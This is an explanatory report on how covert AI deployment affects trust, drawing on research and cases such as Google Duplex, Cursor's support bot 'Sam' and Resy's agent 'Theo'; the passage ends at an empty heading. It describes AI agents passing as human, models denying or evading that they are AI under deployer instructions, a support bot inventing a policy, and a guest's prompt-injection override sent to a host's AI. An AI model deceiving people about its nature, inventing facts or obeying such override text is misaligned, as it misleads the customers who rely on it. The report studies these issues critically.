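# How covert early deployment of AI affects public trust and later backlash

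## What are covert AI deployment and calibrated trust?

Covert deployment means using AI in dealings with people who have not been told and would not reasonably know. Organisations have done this in support chats, phone calls, messages and published articles, and people have sometimes found out later. While the AI stays hidden, people can't learn from these encounters how reliable it is. If they find out, they also have a reason to doubt whoever hid it.

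Suppose a customer asks her internet provider's support chat whether she can cancel her contract without a fee. Maya, a chatty agent with a photograph, tells her she can. Maya is a language model, a program that generates text, and the answer is wrong because the provider does charge a fee. A week later, the customer reads a former employee's post and learns that Maya is not a real person. Users of the code editor Cursor had a similar experience in 2025, when they learned that a support agent was a bot.

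The provider is the deployer, the organisation or person that puts an AI system to use with others. The customer learned of the AI from someone other than the deployer, which is called exposure. Catching it herself would also count. If the provider had written "you are chatting with an AI" at the top of the window, that would have been disclosure. Exposure and disclosure can both reduce trust, and these losses are called the exposure penalty and the disclosure penalty. If 1,000 customers chat with Maya and 50 ever learn that she is software, the recognition rate for those chats is 5%. If this customer now also doubts the support chat at her bank, her distrust has spread from one deployer to another, which is called spillover.

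### Degrees of concealment

A deployer can hide AI more or less actively. The mildest way is to say nothing about whether the customer is chatting with software or a person. Silence is covert only where a reasonable customer would expect a person, which is not the case with a spam filter. A deployer can also bury the disclosure, for example in a terms-of-service clause about "automated tools". This might count as legal notice, but it leaves the customer no better informed than silence would. Giving the software a human name, a photograph and a typing delay is more active because it supplies false evidence that the customer is talking to a person. The most active way is a false denial, where a customer asks whether she is talking to a real person and is told yes.

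These steps are ordered by how deceptive they are, and probably by how much blame follows exposure, but a more deceptive step doesn't always leave people knowing less. If nobody thinks to ask whether AI is being used, silence hides it as completely as a denial would.

Maya is AI that passes as a person. In human-fronted AI, a real employee signs emails that a model drafted or announces a decision that a model made. The customer can hold the employee to account. The employee may also catch some of the model's errors, so the reliability the customer observes comes from both and reveals little about the model alone. Covert research has a different purpose. Researchers place AI among people who do not know of it in order to measure how they respond. Laboratory deception is milder, because participants agree to it in advance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*,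 Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) warned participants in the consent form that the study involved some deception and promised a full debriefing.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of the vocabulary comes from research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley separated misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and noted that this can lead to both misuse and disuse by the people who work with the machine. A decision to hide a chatbot is similar to abuse in that the deployer makes it and the users live with the results, though Parasuraman and Riley were not writing about hidden chatbots.

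In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers Lee and See linked both misuse and disuse of automation to trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, while operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) adds the reverse case, in which people follow a system's output because procedures leave them no alternative. A customer who can reach her provider only through the chat relies on Maya whatever she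 thinks of the answers. A company that counts completed chats is therefore measuring reliance and may learn very little about trust.

Under covert deployment, people can rely on AI without having any attitude towards it, because they believe they are trusting a person. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues that comes close to this. Participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, which was actually the same controller. Trust fell quickly in both conditions when performance declined. Although only the label differed, participants' decisions to delegate followed their trust more closely when they knew they were using a machine. When they thought they were delegating to a colleague, they also considered how trustworthy they themselves appeared to others.

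Trust calibration is how closely trust matches reliability. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, write it as a signed difference between an estimate of the user's trust and an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. In plainer terms:

calibration gap = perceived reliability − actual reliability

A positive gap is overtrust and a negative one is undertrust. Suppose Maya answers 80 questions in 100 correctly.

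Overtrust: before the mistaken fee, the customer expects 95 correct answers in 100.
The gap is 95 − 80 = +15 percentage points.

Undertrust: after it, she expects only 50.
The gap is 50 − 80 = −30 percentage points.

In this example, one bad experience has moved her further from the truth. Ding and colleagues consider trust well calibrated if the gap is within a set threshold, and they suggest a tighter threshold where the risks are higher.

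An overall average can hide errors in a customer's trust. Suppose half the questions concern passwords, where Maya is right 98% of the time, and half concern fees, where Maya is right 62% of the time. A customer who expects 80% on both has an overall gap of zero but trusts Maya too little on passwords and too much on fees. The customer lacks what Lee and See call functional specificity, meaning trust that follows the separate functions of a system. Ding and colleagues had a similar problem with their working prototype, whose estimate of the machine's trustworthiness started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task at hand.

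The formula also requires a known right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, use calibration in the standard sense, as the match between perceived and actual trustworthiness, but argue that researchers have applied it far beyond the well-defined tasks it was made for. Whether the contract allows free cancellation is a matter of fact, but whether the customer would be better off cancelling depends on goals that may change during the conversation, and there may be no correct answer to score the advice against. This objection seems right, and it limits where it makes sense to speak of overtrust. It hardly affects cases where a hidden system gives out a false policy or prints a false fact.

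### Whom people trust, and for what

The customer in the example can trust or distrust at least three things: this system, this deployer and AI in general. Surveys about "trust in AI" can easily conflate them. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, warn that trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in government regulators are not interchangeable. They analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, and found that general optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor of a favourable answer. People's opinions of AI in general can therefore have little to do with how any particular chatbot has performed.

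The deployer matters because few people meet an AI system on its own. According to *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), people trust a whole arrangement of institutions, professionals and ways of holding them to account. Older findings in Lee and See's review suggest that people can judge the parts of such an arrangement separately. Employees' trust in a supervisor and in the organisation depended on different things, and a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Those operators could see which controller had failed, but a customer who has just learned that one "Maya" was software cannot see whether the other support agents she deals with are software too.

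Trust also varies by what it is based on. Lee and See borrow three grounds for trusting someone from research on organisations: ability, integrity (keeping to principles the other person accepts) and benevolence (meaning well by them). Ability corresponds to competence, and the other two together are roughly what people judge when they judge honesty. Competence applies easily to machines, but *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) points out that integrity and benevolence are awkward to apply to software that is not an agent. Lee and See answer that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. By the same reasoning, when a chatbot falsely claims to be a real person, this counts against the honesty of the provider that set the system up or failed to check it. Customers may not make this distinction, since people do attribute motives to machines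 with human traits such as speech.

One revelation can raise one of these judgments and lower the other. A customer who learned the truth after Maya had answered her correctly for six months would have good grounds to think better of the software's competence and worse of the provider's honesty. An average of the two judgments might not change. Trust in the provider's honesty may also be harder to repair. Lee and See cite work by Sitkin and Roth which found that rules and legal guarantees do not restore trust after someone has violated fundamental values, and can undermine it further.

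### Algorithm aversion

Deployers sometimes hide AI because they expect people to rate it unfairly low. The best-known evidence for that expectation is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which gave the phenomenon its name. In the first of its five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well past business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 such forecasts and saw the true results. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. People made 15–29% more error than the model on this task, yet those who had seen the model perform, and so seen it err, chose it less often than those who had not. In three of the four studies that tested it, this held even among people who had watched the model beat the human. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model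 every time, while seeing a human's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one study.

Later work suggests the effect is much less general. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), by the same team, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI (by 0.27 standard deviations) when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, and otherwise favoured humans (by 0.50). For example, people favour AI for sales forecasts but humans for skin cancer diagnosis, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Another meta-analysis,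 *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), found a small average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations that had shrunk to almost nothing in the most recent years.

Some research still finds aversion to AI. AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that found a strong "human superiority effect" for advice, and Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that drivers on a large Asian ridesharing platform resisted AI recommendations that conflicted with their own experience. Still, deployers can no longer assume that an "AI" label will reduce trust, because its effect depends on the task and, it seems, on the year.

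### What experience can teach

Trust in a machine grows mainly from watching it work, according to Lee and See, and people usually have to rely on it before they can watch. Using AI more may therefore bring the public's trust closer to the right level, but perhaps only if people learn whether its answers were right. Jones and colleagues tested part of this idea. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with a language model that argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the always-correct model 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they no longer relied more on the always-correct model, which persuaded them 38% of the time, compared with 48% for the always-wrong one.

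Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) reported a similar failure to learn in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed 418 people in Britain 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, without revealing which were correct, and found no evidence that calibration improved with experience. All of them knew they were judging an AI, so people also need to find out whether the AI was right to calibrate their trust.

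Covert deployment keeps people from knowing they are dealing with an AI, even when they get plenty of feedback. The customer saw the fee on her bill, but she blamed the mistake on Maya, whom she took for a careless employee. Jones and colleagues found that a good track record helped a one-line hint about as much as it helped a full conversation, which suggests that people were learning how far to follow a given cue. If so, people attach a hidden AI's track record to the wrong cue. Lee and See gave a similar warning two decades ago that people who put a machine in the wrong category form distorted expectations of what it can do.

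Experience can calibrate trust in AI only if people know which experiences involved AI, and the argument in the rest of this report depends on this condition.

It applies to trust in AI, and more weakly to trust in a particular service, because a customer can learn that her provider's support chat is wrong about fees without knowing what produces the answers. People also learn about AI from published test results, news and gossip, accurate or not. But the recognition rate limits how much of their first-hand experience can inform their trust in AI. If blunders reveal the software more often than good answers do, the encounters people recognize as AI will make it look worse than it is.

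## How often do people deal with AI without knowing it?

The share of AI encounters that people recognize is hard to calculate. Only deployers know how many encounters involved AI, and they have little reason to publish the number. Users can report only the AI they noticed. Researchers have therefore studied this indirectly, with surveys about times people were unsure whether they were dealing with AI, detectors that scan published text, and tests of whether people can tell AI from humans. The results suggest that people miss a good deal of AI, at least in writing, but the results do not establish a recognition rate for any kind of encounter.

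### When people wonder

The most direct survey comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In March 2026 its researchers asked a representative sample of 503 people in the UK to describe times when they had been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. *REALITYTEST* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62.6% had been unsure at least once. Of the 315 experiences collected, 284 (90.2%) involved customer service, most often in retail and banking. Another 13 involved social media, and 3 involved dating.

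The 62.6% figure measures doubt, so it could overstate or understate how many people have dealt with AI without knowing it. Someone completely fooled by a chatbot would have nothing to report, while someone who suspected a stiff human agent of being a chatbot would count. The figure also records only whether people have ever wondered, so one odd chat in five years counts the same as one a week. Customer service may dominate because companies hide a lot of AI there, or because people have learned to be suspicious there. An AI-written message on a dating app might never make anyone wonder.

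### What happens when people ask

People who suspect they are talking to an AI can ask, but most seem not to. In a separate study, Gausen and colleagues gave 784 people in 49 countries imagined conversations, for example with a bank's support agent, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. About 31% of the 3,152 replies asked directly. Another 18% asked about the other party's life or background ("Are you married?"), and 11% requested something that would be hard for a machine, such as a video call. The largest share, 37%, did not try to find out. Some of these people had misunderstood the task, but others carried on talking, checked whether the company was genuine or gave up. Direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because they could offend a real match. The researchers had told participants to find out, so the share who would ask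 in ordinary life is probably lower than 31%.

Asking whether one is talking to an AI often fails too, even though some laws now require AI to identify itself. Gausen and colleagues put the participants' direct questions to 17 text models and 6 speech models. Each model played a role, such as a bank agent or an AI companion, and had no instructions about whether to disclose that it was AI. A reply counted as disclosure only if the model plainly identified itself as AI, so evasive answers and false claims to be human did not count. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% for the text models and from 10% to 57% for the speech models. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time, and its later GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time.

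The wording of the question affected disclosure even more than the choice of model did. Wording accounted for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, compared with 18% and 10% for the model. Models also disclosed less often in scams and similar deceptions, where an honest answer would help people most, than in ordinary customer service.

A deployer can suppress most of this disclosure. Adding a one-sentence instruction not to reveal that they were AI cut disclosure rates among the three most forthcoming models of each type from 52–78% with the role alone to 3–27%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed close to 90% of the time when it had no role to play and less than 5% of the time under the instruction. Newer models may resist such instructions better, but a false or evasive answer from the models tested could easily have been the deployer's choice.

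If 31% of doubtful users ask directly and models answer at the rates above, roughly 2% to 29% of doubtful users would learn from the answer that they were dealing with a text model when the deployer had left open whether it should say so. If the deployer had told the model to hide it, only 1–8% would learn this from even the most forthcoming models. The true figures could be higher, because this estimate combines imagined conversations with a laboratory test and because an evasive answer can itself reveal the AI. Even so, asking seems to be a weak way to recognize AI.

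### AI that app users do not mention

People may also use AI without thinking of it as AI. For *The AI Invisibility Effect*, Kraishan (2026) collected 1.48 million reviews of 422 popular apps and searched them for 74 terms, such as "machine learning" and "GPT". Of the apps, 47.4% had AI features, but only 11.9% of the reviews mentioned AI. Kraishan concludes that users are often unaware of the AI in their apps.

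The gap is less striking than it looks, because the first percentage is a share of apps and the second is a share of reviews. The 47.4% also partly reflects the sampling, since Kraishan matched 200 apps that had AI with 222 that did not. A fairer figure is 23.7%, the share of reviews of AI apps that mentioned AI.

Even that is weak evidence that the other three-quarters of reviewers had not noticed the AI. Reviews averaged 47 words, and people write them to praise or complain. A user who knows that her photo editor uses AI may write only that it keeps crashing. Some of the apps were chatbots, whose users almost certainly knew they were using AI. Kraishan also identified AI apps partly from AI terms in their descriptions, so in many cases the developer had disclosed the AI. Kraishan acknowledges that interviews or diary studies would be needed to learn whether users were unaware of the AI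 or just did not find it worth mentioning.

Kraishan's second claim is that AI gets worse ratings mainly from people who recognize it, which would give deployers a reason to keep quiet. AI apps averaged 3.28 stars and the others 3.87, a deficit of 0.59. Kraishan then ran a series of regressions, which estimate the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. If recognition were the explanation, most of the deficit should have disappeared when Kraishan added AI mentions to the model, but it only shrank to 0.48. It became an advantage of 0.41 in the last regression, after Kraishan added other controls, such as the length of the review and the number of reviews the app had.

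A more basic problem is that the study's figures conflict on whether AI apps had lower ratings before controls. Kraishan also gives average ratings by type of app, and weighting these by the number of reviews gives AI apps the higher average, 3.71 to 3.30, without any controls. It would therefore be unwise to rely on the reversal.

### AI in newspapers

Newspapers are a clearer case, because readers expect a person to have written a bylined article. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a detector called Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged 9.1% of them, somewhat more than half of those as AI-generated and the rest as a mixture of human and AI writing. The share flagged was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger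 ones. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed the use of AI. Of these newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, and two had banned its use.

False alarms can't explain these numbers. Pangram's maker reports that the detector wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news, and an outside study put the rate at 0.08%. Russell and colleagues tested it on opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody was writing with such tools, and found a rate of 0.10% (5 of 5,029). Even at that rate, fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false alarms. Two of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but in a test sample, a rival detector also flagged 78% of the articles that Pangram had labeled as AI. If the same held for all the flagged articles, both detectors would flag about 7% of all the articles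 studied.

The detector can't show whether the reporter of a "mixed" article had AI draft half of it or only tidy a few paragraphs. Its error rates cover only human writing mistaken for AI, so they don't show how much AI writing it missed.

Russell and colleagues also looked at opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. In the summer of 2025 the detector flagged about 4.6% of them, compared with 0.7% of the same papers' other articles. Most of the writers of the flagged pieces were occasional contributors, including politicians and executives. In these cases the contributor used the AI, and the newspaper may know no more about it than its readers do.

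The researchers checked 100 articles that the detector had labelled AI-generated and found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quote or a wrong statistic, in 41 of them, compared with 5 of 100 articles labelled human-written. Readers who trusted both kinds equally were therefore likely to trust the AI-generated articles too much. Russell and colleagues cite 2025 surveys by the Pew Research Center in which 76% of Americans thought it highly important to know whether a text was AI-generated, and 56% said they would feel less confident about an article if they knew an AI had written it. Publishers may therefore hesitate to disclose their use of AI even though most people consider it important to know.

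### Can people tell?

Non-disclosure matters more because people mostly can't spot AI in short text conversations when someone has tried to disguise it. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), interrogators chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who uses slang, but only 36% of the time without that persona. In a later round of 15-minute conversations, they picked the newer GPT-5, with the same persona, 59% of the time.

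The drop from 73% to 36% matters for covert deployment because creating a persona takes the same sort of effort as giving Maya a name and photograph. If a deployer merely doesn't mention that it is using AI, customers may still have a fair chance of noticing, at least if they are looking.

Interrogators who knew a lot about language models, or used chatbots often, were no more accurate than the rest. Most relied on small talk or questions about feelings and opinions. Those who said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions were the most accurate, but few people would do either with a support agent who might be human.

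Jones and Bergen tested English speakers in the United States. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finns to do better at telling AI from humans in their own language, since models train on much less Finnish than English. Their 36 judges were right 47% of the time, wrong 44% of the time and undecided the rest of the time. Many took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and judgments based on language were wrong more often than right.

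People have been somewhat better at recognizing spoken AI. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were about 73% accurate. However, Gausen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which listeners identified AI-generated speech only 60% of the time.

Most people are little better than chance at telling whether a text was written by AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions like those in online profiles and were right 50–52% of the time. In other work, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people gave human and AI news texts almost the same scores for how human they seemed. This is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because about 98% of the texts were machine-written, leaving little human writing for comparison.

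Unlike most people, those who regularly write with AI can often tell when a text is AI-generated. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes a study in which the majority vote of five such people was wrong on 1 of 300 articles. This seems to conflict with Jones and Bergen's finding that familiarity with chatbots doesn't help people detect AI. The results probably differ because a whole article gives readers much more evidence than chat messages of at most 300 characters, and because a majority vote corrects individual mistakes. If practised readers really are this accurate, a few of them could expose an AI-generated text that thousands of others had read without suspicion.

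### Reading without suspicion

Participants in all of these tests were asked to look for AI, which a covert deployer would never ask people to do. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, November 2026) came closer to ordinary reading. It covers a mild form of human-fronted AI, in which a person drafts a post and a model rewrites it. Each of the 214 participants, all LinkedIn users, saw one real post from before 2020 and three real posts that an AI model had rewritten. They first rated how trustworthy each post seemed, with no mention of AI, and only afterwards judged whether AI had been involved.

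The rewriting made no detectable difference to trust. AI-altered posts scored 0.016 points higher on a five-point scale, well within the margin of error. For some posts, the researchers had told the model to add a new idea. Readers trusted those posts about 0.23 points more than ones the model had only polished, even though nobody had checked the additions.

Participants got 49.1% of the authorship judgments right and answered "don't know" to 13.2%. Joos and colleagues call this near chance, which slightly understates participants' ability. Participants suspected AI in 43% of the altered posts but only 22% of the unaltered ones, so their suspicions had some basis. They still missed most of the altered posts, and when unsure they tended to assume a human author.

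Confidence did little to prevent mistakes. Readers called 10.6% of the altered posts "definitely" human, twice the rate at which they called untouched posts "definitely" AI. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, students' estimates of their own accuracy were somewhat related to their actual accuracy, but online workers' estimates were not.

Joos and colleagues think 43% is probably an upper bound for real life, since nothing in an ordinary feed prompts people to ask who wrote a post. This seems right, and the same reasoning applies to most of the detection studies.

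### What leaves no trace

Better-hidden AI leaves less evidence. Customers who never suspect that a support chat is automated won't report it in a survey, and outsiders can't run a detector on the chat because the text is private. Researchers who do detect hidden AI may be catching the careless users. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters did well at spotting survey answers that participants had written with AI, which the paper attributes mostly to participants making no effort to hide it.

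People may recognize AI more often when it makes mistakes than when it answers well. Participants in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) recognized 58.6% of false AI-written news items as AI but only 44.6% of truthful ones. The false items were fabricated news, so the gap may not apply to a chatbot that unintentionally misstates a fee.

As a loose guess, readers recognize AI-written news between 3.5% and 43% of the time. The lower figure is the share of flagged newspaper articles in the manual check that disclosed AI, and the higher is the share of altered posts that LinkedIn readers caught when asked to look. The rate is probably nearer the lower figure, because few newspaper readers are looking. Outsiders can't make even a loose guess for support chats and phone calls, the encounters people most often report having doubts about, because only the deployers hold the records needed.

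## What happened when hidden AI in customer service and chat support came to light?

Hidden AI in customer service sometimes comes to light, though the organizations that use it rarely open their records. Concealment alone has drawn criticism, even when the AI worked well. In the cases below, however, the only customers known to have left had received a wrong answer or had a problem that support never solved.

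These cases are a skewed sample because journalists tend to hear about hidden AI when it blunders, when the deployer is famous, or when the person who catches it is a writer. They have nothing to report when a hidden chatbot answers well for years. The cases can therefore show what people object to when they find out, but not how often hidden AI fails or how often its discovery leads to a backlash.

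### Google Duplex

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, demonstrated Duplex, a system that phones businesses on a user's behalf. It called a hair salon and a restaurant, and the people who answered apparently took it for a person. According to Leviathan and Matias (2018), in *Google Duplex*, the system said "hmm" and "uh" while it was still processing because people in Google's user studies found such calls more natural. It also sometimes paused before answering a complicated sentence. The stated purpose was to make the calls comfortable, but the filler words and pauses also gave the people who answered false evidence that the caller was human. Duplex could do this only in a few narrow tasks, such as booking appointments, and could not hold a general conversation.

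Scientific American's *So, Umm, Google Duplex's Chatter Is Not Quite Human* reported that the audience applauded the demonstration but that unease soon followed. It quoted one critic who found it "morally wrong" for the voice to act like a human and deceive people, and another who called it "horrible and so obviously wrong". These critics objected to the concealment, not to a booking error, even though only a haircut or a dinner was at stake. However, they had watched the demonstration, and the employees who took the calls might have minded less, or more.

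Google itself announced Duplex to the public, so the AI was hidden only from the businesses it called. Google did not say how long this lasted. Leviathan and Matias could already report that Duplex completed most of its tasks without human help, so it had presumably made many calls by then.

Their announcement called transparency "a key part" of a good experience and promised to experiment with ways of providing it. After the demonstration, Google vice president Rishi Chandra told Scientific American that the company wanted to be "very transparent" with restaurants about where the call came from. Google launched Duplex in four locations that November and extended it to 43 US states in March 2019. The Spoon's *Google's Duplex AI Assistant Makes Restaurant Reservation* describes an early call, filmed by a reporter in San Francisco, in which Duplex opened by saying that it was booking for a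 client and calling from Google. This disclosure was incomplete, since a person can also call from Google. By May 2019 Duplex was identifying itself much more clearly, as Google's automated booking service.

By 2019, people were making many of the calls for Google's Duplex reservation service. The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) reported that, according to Google, a human started about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15% of the others. That leaves about 64% of calls (0.75 × 0.85) that the AI handled alone. The newspaper tried Duplex more than a dozen times and got four reservations, three of which were made by people.

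One of those three calls went to Jimmy Tran, a waiter at a Thai restaurant in California, whose phone showed "Google Assistant" as the caller. When someone asked whether he was a robot, the caller laughed and said he wasn't. "It was perfectly human," Tran said afterwards. The caller was a person working in a call center. This was the reverse of covert AI deployment, because a person was labeled as AI. A waiter who took the call for AI would have credited Google's software with a person's conversational skills, and so trusted it too much.

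The AI did well on the one booking it made by itself. The restaurant's manager, Jin Park, kept asking it to repeat the date and party size, and it did. When he asked whether there would be children, it replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure. Park thought the call had gone perfectly.

*Google Duplex is Using Humans to Make Restaurant Reservations* (2019) criticised Google for not revealing that it used human callers. The criticism is only partly fair. Leviathan and Matias had written in 2018 that the system would hand a task it couldn't complete to a human operator, but they had not said that people would make some of the calls from the start. Google said it used people out of respect for businesses, for example when it was unsure whether a restaurant took reservations, and that it would slowly reduce human involvement.

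### Cursor's "Sam"

In April 2025, Cursor, a code editor made by the startup Anysphere, began logging some users out when they switched devices. One of them emailed support and got a reply signed "Sam", which said that a core security policy limited each subscription to one device. The user posted about this on Reddit and Hacker News, where other customers were furious. The company corrected the claim about three hours later, according to CX Network's *Chatbot hallucination at Anysphere sparks customer backlash and subscription cancellations*. Michael Truell, a cofounder, wrote that there was no such policy and that the answer had come from "a front-line AI support bot".

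Customers had apparently not been told that Sam was software. After the incident, Truell announced that AI replies to support emails "are now clearly labeled as such" (quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*), which implies that they were not clearly labeled before. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, blamed the uproar on Cursor's failure to tell users that its support "person" was a bot. Neither Goldman nor CX Network described Sam denying that it was AI.

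They also did not report how long Sam had been answering emails or how often it had been right. Truell said the company used AI as the first filter for support email, so Sam may well have given many correct answers besides the wrong one that became public.

The timing suggests that customers cancelled because of the supposed one-device policy rather than because they had discovered hidden AI. CX Network described customers calling the policy "asinine" and "unacceptable", and some cancelling, before the correction arrived. These customers believed that Cursor had restricted them to one device, and they would presumably have been just as angry if a human employee had announced it. Goldman attributed separate complaints about transparency to "some" users.

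The number of cancellations is also unclear, and none of these accounts gives a figure. Goldman described a wave of cancellations, CX Network reported many threats to cancel and some actual cancellations, and CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025) mentioned only threats.

Hiding the AI probably still made things worse. A reply from a named support agent looks like an official statement. If the answer had been marked as AI, customers might have double-checked it before cancelling over it.

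Sam's answer may not have been entirely invented either. *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a thread on Cursor's forum, includes a reply to a customer in the company's voice: "you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time". Replies in *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, another thread there, give similar advice and warn that simultaneous use may look like misuse to the system. If staff wrote these replies, their advice was fairly close to Sam's, although Sam's was stricter, and it would be unfair to blame the AI for all the confusion.

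The company refunded the user who had raised the issue, fixed the fault behind the logouts and labelled its AI replies, but it kept using Sam. In *Cursor Support Email Replies*, a later forum thread, a customer who calls Sam an "AI bot" describes sending five emails and hearing from nobody else, even though Sam had promised to connect him with a human. Another customer reports waiting a week for a person after a similar promise. In *Need help after emailing hi@cursor (sam responded)*, a customer with an urgent problem also could not get past Sam. Forum staff then offered to help, so customers could reach a person by complaining in public. None of these customers complains of having been deceived. The label seems to have dealt with the concealment but not with the lack of human replies.

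The company remained enthusiastic about automated support. In December 2025, Truell told a conference that an internal AI help desk handled 80% of employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). By then, investors valued the company at $29 billion, compared with the nearly $10 billion under discussion in April. The incident did not cripple the business, although a valuation is a poor measure of customers' trust.

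### "Theo" and the Verizon chat

Theo, a restaurant's text-messaging agent, was exposed as AI in 2026 while working as intended, whereas Sam was exposed by a mistake. *The Hidden Cost of Undisclosed AI in Customer Service*, a rewrite of a PCWorld article, describes how the PCWorld writer booked a table through the reservation platform Resy and received a warm message from Theo asking about dietary restrictions and whether the party was celebrating anything. The writer mentioned Mother's Day. After several more messages, Theo asked whether to save Mother's Day "for your future visits too, or just for this one", as *How to Spot and Handle AI Customer Service Interactions* quotes it. The writer realized at once that Theo was a bot.

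The restaurant hid its use of AI for one short conversation, and the service was fine, but the writer still felt foolish and betrayed and became more suspicious of the restaurant. The writer kept the reservation because Mother's Day brunch is hard to book, so a restaurant that counted only cancellations would conclude that hiding the AI had done no harm.

The same writer had also dealt with a medical provider's phone agent that did not identify itself as AI. The writer eventually realized it was AI because it replied a little too quickly and its tone became rote. This bothered the writer less than Theo had. *The Hidden Cost of Undisclosed AI in Customer Service* attributes the difference to Theo's human name and friendly chat about a family occasion, which made the deception seem more deliberate. That is plausible, but the phone agent also stuck to scheduling and passed prescription and medical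 questions to a person. One writer's two encounters can't show which difference mattered more.

Verizon's live chat is a much weaker case. In June, *Verizon Replacing Its Customer Service Personnel With AI* (Sohail, 2026) reported that the company was using chatbots in place of people and that customers were angry about it. The evidence was a Reddit post. A customer had disputed a support agent's explanation of her connection problem, and the reply began, "You know what, that is an excellent catch, and you are 100% right." She thought this sounded like ChatGPT.

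A chatbot is only one possible author of the reply. An employee could have pasted in text that a model had drafted, or could simply write in a style that resembles AI. The customer herself refers to "the rep". Sohail quotes no confirmation from Verizon that it used AI in the chat, and doesn't say whether the chat window carried a notice. The former employee whom Sohail quotes complains about offshore call centers, not AI. The post therefore can't establish covert deployment, but it does show that a company can lose goodwill when customers only suspect it of using AI, a suspicion that may have been wrong in this case.

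### AI callers and hosts

Eight years after the Duplex demonstration, restaurants are again getting calls from machines that sound human. *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported in November that British restaurants were struggling with automated booking requests, just as Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) described a call to Dave Strauss, who co-owns the London restaurant Bouchon Racine and answers its phone himself. The caller sounded very realistic but slightly off, so Strauss asked whether it was a bot. "Yes this is an AI booking process," it replied. Strauss told it never to call again, but found this unsatisfying because it didn't argue back.

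The caller may not have been Muse, which had launched in Britain only that week. The AI admitted what it was when asked, but that did not placate Strauss. He may have objected to the initial concealment, but restaurants also have a practical complaint about the number of calls, which an announcement at the start of each one would not reduce. Resy banned bots after automated agents swarmed restaurants on its platform.

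Some Airbnb hosts use AI to answer guests under the hosts' own names, which is closer to human-fronted AI. 404 Media's *Airbnb Hosts Don't Want to Talk to Guests Anymore* describes a guest who told hosts Alexis and Peter to forget all prior instructions, hand over their instruction file and help with a French toast recipe. The reply offered a recipe and mentioned the property's two kitchens. The guest had used one of the tricks that worked best in Jones and Bergen's tests.

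### When nobody was angry

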